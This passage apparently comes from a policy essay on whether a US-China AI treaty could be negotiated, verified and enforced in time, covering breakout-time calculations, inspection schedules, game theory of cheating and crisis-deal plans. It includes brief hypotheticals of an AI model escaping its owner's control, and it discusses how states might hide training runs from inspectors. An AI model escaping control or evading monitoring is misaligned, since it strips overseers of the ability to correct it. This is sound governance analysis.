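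The hardest objection to answer concerns military work. The same data centre may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and weapons research, and no army will let a rival's inspectors read its files. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors could visit one without entering the other. The military would still need some uninspected chips. The parties could agree on a number too small to train a dangerous model, but that number would fall as algorithms improved, and each side would have to trust the other's count.

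A version of embedded inspection may be tested inside American companies first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants each leading company to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, to check that it follows the safety practices it claims. That would show how much an embedded inspector can find out, but not whether a government would admit inspectors from a rival country.

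Choussat and Khoja are right that governments could start inspecting without waiting for inventions. They conclude that a global slowdown is "just a question of political will", but that will is lacking partly because monitoring technology is missing. Governments would need far more political will to accept an agreement that exposes every secret than one that exposes a few, and monitoring equipment could reduce how much they have to expose.

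Past arms control agreements offer them some support. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 such agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went to agreements such as START (58.69) and the INF Treaty (53.74), between two rivals that each had reason to demand strict checks. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptional cases better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on much deeper inspections than a treaty among 190 countries would allow. Wan and colleagues also expect full access to AI systems and training data to be significantly harder to justify than lighter reporting rules.

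### Why better monitoring may not shorten the talks

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Each side has to see enough to know that the other is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. There may therefore be no level of access that both sides accept.

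*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between missile silos and biology in how hard it is to verify. Missile silos are comparatively easy because they are large, stay in one place and do one thing. Biology is hard because a tank may be brewing beer, making vaccines or growing a weapon, in a factory full of commercial secrets. Large AI data centres are easy to find, but an inspector checking what one is doing may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computers and where its bottlenecks are.

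Technical evidence also cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Each number reflected a government's judgment, rather than a scientific calculation, about how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying to risk. The two governments also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests.

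Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe how opponents of a nuclear test ban used doubts about detecting violations. They could point out, correctly, that a country might be able to muffle an underground explosion, and then treat any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters could reply that muffling a test would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Both arguments were partly technical, but neither side could establish how much risk was too much. People will have the same argument about an AI treaty, over how small a hidden training run inspectors must be able to detect.

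Daley thinks that in AI these problems will make each other worse. A country that fears espionage restricts what it shares. That leaves its rival uncertain, and critics in the rival's capital use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks expose more secrets, which increases the first country's fear. Better AI speeds up this cycle because it helps analysts learn more from whatever a country shares. Records of chip use that look harmless today could later reveal when a company runs its experiments. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

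Daley argues from history and doesn't measure how strong this effect would be. Better verification has also clearly helped in some cases. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of checking missiles with widening the options for arms control late in the Cold War, which eventually made the INF Treaty possible. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, in a joint experiment that Amodo's engineers cite as a model. Two years later, the governments signed new verification rules and ratified two treaties that had been pending since the 1970s.

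The difference probably lies in how much a method reveals for the assurance it gives. A seismometer in another country can detect an explosion without showing how the bomb works. A tool that could prove no forbidden training had happened, and reveal nothing else, would give diplomats less to argue about, while one that only gathered more data might prolong the talks. Daley wants designers to aim for "filterability", which would let the inspected country check exactly what information left the building. Engineers have not yet shown that they can achieve this against a hostile state. The equipment would also have to give warning before a forbidden model was finished and copied.

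Joint technical work can start long before governments agree on a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later built many of its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whose monitoring system has 337 facilities. The treaty talks took less than three years, but they did not open until 1994, after the Cold War had ended. The group's work helped diplomats reach an agreement once talks began, but it did little to make the talks start sooner. Participants at Cankaya's workshop were divided over whether working AI verification would change political leaders' decisions.

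Twenty years would be far too long for AI. Daley suggests short rounds of testing that the parties could revise quickly, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings between scientists. The Geneva group worked because it included experts from both sides of the Cold War, who learned what the instruments could do before their governments argued about it. An equivalent group for AI would need Chinese members, but China has hardly anyone working on the problem.

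## Whether a violation could be detected in time to stop it

Governments that got a treaty into force in time would have another deadline to meet whenever somebody broke it. Inspectors would have to notice the violation and make sure it was real. Governments would then have to agree on a response and carry it out before the violator finished. The condition is:

*time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act < breakout time*

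Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from the first forbidden step to the forbidden capability. Negotiators can partly choose it by limiting in the treaty how much equipment each country keeps and where, but they have little control over how much time they get before a treaty.

Late detection is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear weapons. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them, and IAEA inspectors could check its account afterwards. A finished AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another country within hours. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the model.

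### How nuclear inspectors count the time

The IAEA estimates that a country would need 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, to make one bomb. It then estimates the conversion time, which is how long the country would need to turn that material into metal bomb parts if it already had the necessary factories and had made the bomb's other components. Finally, it sets a timeliness goal, the longest it should take inspectors to discover that material is missing.

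| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The detection goals only roughly match the conversion times. A country with plutonium metal could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. The goals also leave no time after detection for governments to debate the evidence or act on it.

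The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed time for those later steps. Its negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran therefore gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. If Iran objected to inspectors visiting a suspicious site, the dispute could last up to 24 days, which was tolerable when producing the uranium for a bomb would take a year.

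The margin disappeared after the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran expanded its enrichment. In July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants, but a 24-day dispute would have lasted longer than the breakout.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it for its first 17 years. Around the time the treaty entered into force in 1975, the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The secret weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

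In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and outsiders could not inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and Soviet officials still denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

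Nearly every step needed to detect the violation in time and stop it failed. Suspicion arose after four years, and confirmation took another ten. A government that wanted to act could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Daley notes that governments later failed to add inspections, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. Sverdlovsk shows how long a government can defend a false explanation, even after people have died, when outsiders have no right to visit.

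### Breakout time under a proposed AI treaty

The most detailed proposal for an AI treaty comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on the number of calculations that go into training a model:

- Above 10^22 operations, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who can also monitor the run.
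- Above 10^23 operations, nobody may do further training on a model that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model at all.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, keeps the same numbers. They are strict enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the maximum.

The time a violator needs to pass a limit depends on the number of chips and how fast they work. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers have commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. A thousand such chips do 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume a faster, less precise number format that gives about 10^15 useful operations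 a second per chip, which they call realistic but optimistic.

| Chips | Time to 10^24 at 4 × 10^14 a second | Time at MIRI's faster rate | How easily governments could find the chips, according to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Very hard; the agreement lets people keep this many without monitoring |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
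| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

A violator therefore has to choose between speed and secrecy. A big cluster finishes before anyone could respond, but governments would probably know about it beforehand. A cluster of 1,000 chips is easier to hide and still finishes within a month, so clusters of that size may be the hardest to police.

Under the agreement, each country must update its list of chip clusters every 90 days. A list that may be 90 days old is too old to give warning of a training run that takes 29 days, or one that takes three. Scher and colleagues therefore require continuous monitoring at declared sites, and chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough must stay switched off. For hidden sites, warning has to come mostly from finding the chips before training starts, so the agreement also tracks chips from the factory.

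Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations, below the level they expect to be dangerous, because nobody knows where that level is. The gap gives governments extra time. If a dangerous system took, for example, 10^27 operations with current methods, a country that expelled the inspectors and used 100,000 chips would break the rule after 7 hours but would need 289 days to build the system.

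Better algorithms would shrink that gap. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, the 289 days would become 96 after one year, 32 after two and 11 after three. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, and a similar advance would cut the 289 days to 40 with little warning. The agreement restricts research as well as training mainly because of such algorithmic progress. The head of its technical body could also lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

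Breakout takes even less time for a country that already has a strong model, because it can skip most of the training. A thousand chips could pass the limit on further training (10^23 operations) in about three days, and 10,000 chips could do so in 7 hours. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were already above the 10^24 limit, and anyone could download many of them. Daley adds that letting a reasoning model work longer on a problem can produce new abilities without any training run.

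When Scher and colleagues wrote, existing AI systems did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. They warned that a treaty signed after AI systems gained that ability would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and that these controls would be more invasive. Anthropic's estimate that its models led 26% of its research in August 2026 suggests that this change is already under way. A treaty signed now would probably need to cover more than MIRI's thresholds do.

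### From suspicion to response

MIRI's agreement sets out how countries would deal with a suspected violation:

1. A country that suspects another tells it so. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
2. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspicious site, and the accused country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours.
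3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Protective Actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort except in emergencies. A country that takes one must publicly explain its targets and say what would make it stop.

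The agreement treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This should save time, because nobody has to prove what the violator intended.

Still, the procedure is slow compared with the breakout times. If the accused country takes its full five days to explain, inspectors arrive a day later, the inspection and ruling take three days, and shutting the site down takes another three, the response takes 12 days. With 1,000 hidden chips, that leaves 17 of the 29 days to detect the violation. At MIRI's faster rate, it leaves none. With 10,000 chips, the run would end before the accused country had to explain itself. The council could save time by ordering an inspection immediately.

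More seriously, the council can order an inspection only by consensus. China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one of an American site, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint about its anthrax. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it within 12 hours. But no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

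Each country could still use its own intelligence services, and any party may take Protective Actions on credible evidence before the council reviews them. So in a dispute between the two strongest members, the formal procedure could stall and leave the accuser to choose between doing nothing and acting alone. Today the two countries have no agreed procedure for such a dispute. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September have no means of verification or enforcement.

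Sanctions would probably work too slowly to stop a training run in progress. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not agree to the nuclear deal until July 2015. The threat of sanctions might deter a country, but only something that works within days can stop a run that takes weeks. This is a good reason to gather chips into a few known sites, where governments can cut the power or switch the chips off remotely. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give much more time. Scher and colleagues think a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer monitoring because it lets people keep using existing AI.

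The most common objections are about mistakes and war. Faster detection means acting on weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms. If monitors assessed 500 sites every day and raised a false alarm in one assessment per thousand, they would raise about 180 a year. MIRI's agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Monitors could check most alarms in other ways, but a hurried government might not wait. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after UN inspectors had searched for months without finding them. The agreement forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for changing a government, but it has no court to enforce that.

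Parties to the agreement also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. A country would probably not keep this promise after a rival had bombed one of its data centres, especially if it thought the accusation was false.

The hardest case is a violator with nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that saving the human race would justify limited military action or even war, and that governments should say so clearly in advance to avoid miscalculation. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and American officials' estimates of how far the strike set back its nuclear program ranged from months to about two years. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and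 1964, before China had tested a bomb, and decided not to. The two countries most able to violate an AI treaty both have nuclear weapons, so threats of force would probably be least credible against them.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that such a war is unlikely because no leader who understood the danger would cheat. They accept that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might gamble, but they think the real odds are far worse. Whether a treaty would hold therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the odds.

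### When cheating pays

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. The paper's basic model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other.

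The table shows what the disagreement depends on, using invented numbers for one country's payoffs. Its rival has the same choices and payoffs.

| | Rival keeps the treaty | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the treaty** | 3 | 0 |
| **Break the treaty** | *T* | 1 |

If *T*, the reward for cheating on a rival who complies, is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries cheat. If *T* is 2, it is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a stag hunt has two stable outcomes. Each side cooperates if it expects the other to, and otherwise cheats. Fortune (2026) published an argument that competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race.

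Detection can change the game by lowering *T*. Suppose a violator that finishes before anyone stops it gets 10 and one that gets caught gets 0. If *p* is the chance of finishing, *T* = 10*p*, and cheating is better than complying when *p* is above 30%.

In the example of 1,000 hidden chips, somebody had to notice within 17 days. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at random times, on average once every *m* days, and always recognise a violation when they see it. The chance that none comes within 17 days is *p* = e^(−17/m). Random timing matters because a violator who knew the schedule could start the day after a visit.

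| Average time between inspections | Chance that the violator finishes | Reward for cheating, *T* | How sure a country must be that its rival complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 83% | 8.3 | Cheating pays regardless |
| 30 days | 57% | 5.7 | Cheating pays regardless |
| 14 days | 30% | Just under 3 | 97% |
| 7 days | 9% | 0.9 | 32% |
| 1 day | Almost none | 0 | 25% |

A country's best choice switches from cheating to complying as visits go from monthly to weekly. The last column shows that with fortnightly visits, a country should comply only if it is almost certain that its rival will too, while with weekly visits a one-in-three chance is enough. Wagman (2026) also argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Better inspections therefore make cheating less attractive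 and reduce how much trust the two countries need.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly's companion article, argues that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their case for restraint depends on outsiders detecting violations in time. A method that detected every violation, but only after two months, could not stop a 29-day run, though the fear of later punishment might still deter some countries.

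So far the example has assumed that a finished model only benefits its owner. Suppose instead that the model might escape control, and that its owner would lose 100 if it did. If the chance of escape is above about 6%, cheating is worse than complying even if nobody would ever notice. At 5%, cheating is still better if nobody is watching, which matches Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about a reckless leader. Similarly, cooperation becomes possible in Root's model once it includes risks that build up over time, such as misaligned AI.

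### When the lead might be decisive

These results change if whoever finishes first could dominate everyone else permanently. If the prize rises from 10 to 100, inspectors have to come every five days on average instead of every two weeks, and the chance of disaster needed to deter an unwatched violator rises from about 6% to nearly 50%. A leader might therefore accept that AI could kill everyone and still think the gamble worthwhile. In Root's paper, "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first both make the rivalry less stable.

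Some argue that the prize could not be that large because the United States and China are only months apart in AI. AI Frontiers argues that a country that automated AI research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, or could lose control of its systems soon after starting. If so, whether the prize is worth the danger depends on how likely a leader thinks each outcome is.

A country confident of a lasting lead also has little reason to sign. Daley expects the side that is behind to welcome shared warnings and the leader to refuse them, because a warning would weaken the leader's advantage. Lawfare published an argument that a truce makes more sense the closer the two sides are, since both would then get transformative AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power. If so, the American lead gives Washington more room to slow down alone but less reason to accept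 a treaty's limits.

Equal rules would also give the two countries unequal breakout times, because the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, by IFP's estimate. If each country hid the same small share of its chips, and China hid 1,000, the United States would hide 16,000. China would need 29 days to pass 10^24 operations, and the United States would need less than two. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to demand faster inspections in America than they accepted at home, or a cap on the total number of chips. The Iran deal is a model for a cap, since negotiators chose its limits on centrifuges and uranium to get the breakout time they wanted. But Iran accepted cuts to its equipment under heavy sanctions, while the United States would have the most to give up under a cap on chips.

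## Proposals for reaching a treaty in a short window, and the alternatives

Guest's four years of negotiation would last longer than most of the windows that worried forecasters describe. Some people who want a treaty would do part of the work before governments become alarmed. Others would sign a rough agreement in a crisis, or slow AI down to give diplomats more time. People who think a treaty is unrealistic would rely instead on threats or on a national lead in AI.

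A treaty is feasible only if negotiation, entry into force and verification together take less time than the warning lasts. The proposals change different parts of this condition.

| Proposal | What it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch, adopted in stages | Moves verification work and some negotiation to before recognition | Governments paying to prepare for a danger they do not yet fear |
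| Conditional treaty | Moves the whole treaty to before recognition | A trigger that governments agree on early and then obey |
| Emergency deal | Cuts the first negotiation to weeks | Washington and Beijing taking alarm at about the same time |
| Pacing, or a halt by one country | Lengthens the window | A slowdown that covers research as well as large training runs |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Does without a treaty | Rivals seeing and disrupting each other's projects in time |
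| Keeping a national lead | Does without a treaty, or lengthens the window | The leading country noticing danger in its own systems and stopping |

### An off switch, built in stages

Barnett and Scher want governments to have the technical means, laws and institutions to halt dangerous AI work before anybody decides whether to use them. They think this off switch should appeal even to people who doubt that AI could escape control, because the same powers would help against terrorists. It could have levels, from a short pause in one kind of activity to a worldwide halt lasting decades. The smallest useful version might cover only the United States. One of their open questions is whether an American president could legally stop AI development tomorrow, and finding out during a crisis would use up some of the time left to act.

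Much of the preparation is ordinary administrative work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments record where AI chips are, pay for trials of monitoring equipment and satellite checks, and set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. They also ask governments not to build secret data centres, which would make a later agreement harder. They then sketch a path from these steps to their full agreement.

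| Stage | What the United States and China would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips | Trump reported agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details |
| 2. Communication | Open secure channels, disclose important systems every year, announce large training runs in advance | They had agreed on an incident channel, but not on disclosures or advance notice |
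| 3. Limits | Negotiate a ban on training above 10^24 operations and test ways of checking chips | Not started |
| 4. Full agreement | Put the limits, inspections and research restrictions into effect | Not started |

After that, the world would work on making superintelligence safe, and build it only after succeeding. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path and give no dates, so nobody can check whether it fits inside a particular window. Its value depends on how much the early stages would shorten later talks. In the illustrative calculation with a median window of two years, cutting Guest's four years to two would raise the chance that the treaty comes first from 23% to 50%, provided the two countries negotiated seriously. The Chernobyl conventions show that talks go much faster when governments have already half accepted a text. There is no comparable evidence that hotlines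 and disclosures would halve the length of talks on a ban.

The obvious difficulty is political will. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders who understood the risk would act, since even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough, and that the early stages are modest enough to start now. Events since July 2026 partly support them, because governments adopted several modest measures within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

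It is less clear that easy first steps lead to harder ones. The 1985 Vienna Convention on ozone required no cuts, but diplomats added the Montreal Protocol to it two and a half years later. The 1963 test ban instead weakened the push for a full ban, because it ended most of the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. The superpowers went on testing underground for decades. A first-stage agreement on AI could similarly let leaders claim that they had dealt with the problem.

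Supporters of early action also argue that a treaty will get harder to enforce. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, and that satellites can see data centres. Within a few years, however, better algorithms and hardware could let somebody build a dangerous system with too few resources for anyone to monitor. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, admits that there is "minimal appetite in Washington" for cooperation, but says that people were once as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear record is weak evidence for treaties, because fear of retaliation probably explains much of the restraint. The monitoring argument is stronger because it depends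 only on trends in algorithms and chips that are already under way.

An off switch would also be dangerous in the wrong hands. Barnett and Scher ask how to protect it from hackers and from leaders who want to seize power, and how many false alarms to accept. Scher and colleagues mention going further than their own draft by having American and Chinese officials install killswitches in each other's chip clusters. Either side could then permanently shut off the other's chips, which would make it much harder to abandon the agreement. But each government could also use the killswitches to attack the other's economy, for example in a war over Taiwan. Neither is likely to accept that until it fears AI more than it fears its rival.

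### A treaty that waits for a trigger

A government that refuses to stop AI development today might still promise to stop it later. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and others recommended such "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, built on this idea with its proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in TIME. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The treaty would not restrict existing systems or single-purpose AI, so signatories would give up little at first.

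Governments would finish negotiating before they were alarmed. The remaining condition would be:

*time to notice the trigger + time to decide + time to stop training < time from the trigger to the point of no return*

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and described how such a treaty might work. Developers whose training runs passed a compute threshold would have to let public AI safety institutes test their models during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make sure the developer paused. The rules would ideally cover military models too.

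The reviewed proposals set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A thousand H100 chips would reach the lowest figure in about 42 minutes and the highest in about 289 days. Agreeing on a figure within this 10,000-fold range would take some negotiation, but the threshold only determines which models the institutes examine.

When the halt begins depends mostly on whether governments must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe both positions. One researcher, Righetti, assumes that governments would have to prove danger, and therefore wants tests that would convince anybody, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and a colleague think developers should have to prove safety. Under Righetti's approach, the halt can't begin until somebody has built a dangerous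 model, and the trial delays it further.

Under Miotti's approach, the halt might start on the first day. The article in TIME suggested letting developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control was below 0.002% a year, a limit it compared to that for nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers calculate such small risks by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody can yet do this for AI. To show it from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, developers would need about 150,000 system-years without one loss of control. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If governments applied the limit strictly, probably no advanced general model could pass. The treaty would then amount to a ban, and governments that had signed because they expected to give up little would have a strong reason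 to loosen the test.

Another weakness is that the public institutes chosen as judges are independent of AI companies but not of their own governments. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. The US government would have to believe a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and the Chinese government would have to trust an American institute that spends little of its small budget on loss of control.

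The events of 2026 give little reason to expect a quick decision. OpenAI took about a week to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, and the European Commission took more than four months to get as far as planning an investigation. Tests at fixed intervals also become less useful as progress speeds up, because models change more between tests. Scholefield and colleagues concede that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they recommend compulsory incident reports.

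IFP applies the same if-then idea to research. Governments would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, governments would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Governments could respond faster to a measurable threshold than to an expert judgement, though companies might find ways around the threshold. IFP says AI could still improve much faster than it does now under this kind of pacing. That makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it would gain less time.

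### What came of earlier deadlines

Campaigners have already asked for agreements by particular dates. In March 2023 an open letter called on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Elon Musk signed it, but Amodei and Altman did not, and none of the leading laboratories paused. Amodei says in The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that he did not sign because models at the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to do much deceiving or hacking.

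Even people who feared AI had doubts about a six-month pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among them whose organisers could not find anybody to defend the simple version. Most thought the companies needed that long to prepare their next large training run anyway.

The call for AI red lines in September 2025 was more ambitious. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, urged governments to agree within about 15 months, by the end of 2026, on international limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. By December 5, 2026, governments had not agreed on any binding limit. The closest steps were the incident channel between the United States and China and the 22 leaders' request that the UN consider a new body.

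The deadline was probably unrealistic for anything as broad as CHARTS. Even if both governments had become alarmed on the day of the call, Guest's estimates would put the chance of signing such an agreement within 15 months well under 1%, though a few narrow prohibitions might have been quicker. The countries that wrote the cluster bomb treaty met their deadline, but they had set it themselves after agreeing on the goal. People outside government set the red-lines date, and no government faced consequences for missing it.

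### A deal made in a crisis

If governments put off all of this until a president is frightened, they will have to improvise. The author of a plan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026 expects that moment to look more like the Cuban Missile Crisis than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 1962 President Kennedy and about 15 advisers made the main decisions over 13 days. The plan allows two to four weeks for the emergency. Three phases follow:

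- **An interim deal, to gain about three months.** The leading American companies sign a charter and check each other's compliance, and Washington makes a rough bargain with Beijing. The two governments restrict the largest data centres so that nobody trains a system capable of recursive self-improvement. They rely on spies, satellites and inspectors, and accept checks that are crude and intrusive.
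- **A durable deal, with no fixed date.** Other countries join, Congress may become involved, and better verification replaces the crude checks.
- **Safe superintelligence, if people want it.** Developers build it only once they know how to do so safely and have enough support.

Kennedy's problem was simpler in two ways. He and Khrushchev were afraid of the same war, and American aircraft could photograph the missiles he wanted the Soviet Union to remove. When Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors, the Americans counted the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

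Verifying compliance with an interim AI deal would be harder but may be possible. Under the plan, inspectors could concentrate on the few data centres thought capable of running the training that matters. One reader suggested that they could look for the fast network cables that large training runs need. This would reveal little about a company's secrets. It would not stop the other side from using its chips for research, but it might be good enough for a few months.

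Both governments are much less likely to be frightened at once. Guest was not sure that Beijing would become alarmed even within a year of Washington, and the emergency stage lasts a month at most. If an American president were ready to act and Beijing were not, the president would have to offer China something else, such as access to chips.

The three months may also gain less time than they seem to. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run gained only two or three days because other research continued. Stopping the largest runs in both countries would gain more, but less than three months if researchers kept improving their algorithms on smaller computers. The author leaves open whether the deal should also slow research and chip accumulation.

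The interim deal then has to last until the durable one is ready. New START was the fastest to negotiate of the agreements with serious limits and inspections, and it took a year with an earlier treaty to copy. Suppose the interim deal needs renewing every three months and each renewal has a 90% chance of success. The deal would have a 73% chance of lasting through a one-year negotiation, but only a 21% chance of lasting through a four-year one. Leaders could reduce this risk by keeping the deal in force until one side gives notice that it is withdrawing.

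The interim nuclear deal with Iran is a closer precedent than Cuba. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its programme for six months and accept daily inspections of its main enrichment plants, in return for limited relief from sanctions. The parties repeatedly extended the deal, and it held until they reached the full agreement in July 2015, so a temporary deal can last beyond its original deadline. But the IAEA's inspectors already worked in Iran and knew what to measure, and the dispute was more than ten years old.

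The plan estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on AI verification and that a crisis would multiply that number by 100 or even 1,000. It therefore recommends postponing advanced monitoring hardware, which governments can pay for later, and working now on tools that officials would understand and trust on the first day. Its model is Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, which began about seven months before the United States authorised its first vaccine. But scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses, and money cannot speed up work that engineers must do one step after another. The advice is probably right about the first month, but if nobody starts the slow engineering beforehand, the crude interim deal will have to last for years.

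### Slowing the companies down

Slowing AI development would allow more time for a treaty without speeding up the negotiations. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help because competition law may forbid some of this coordination. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

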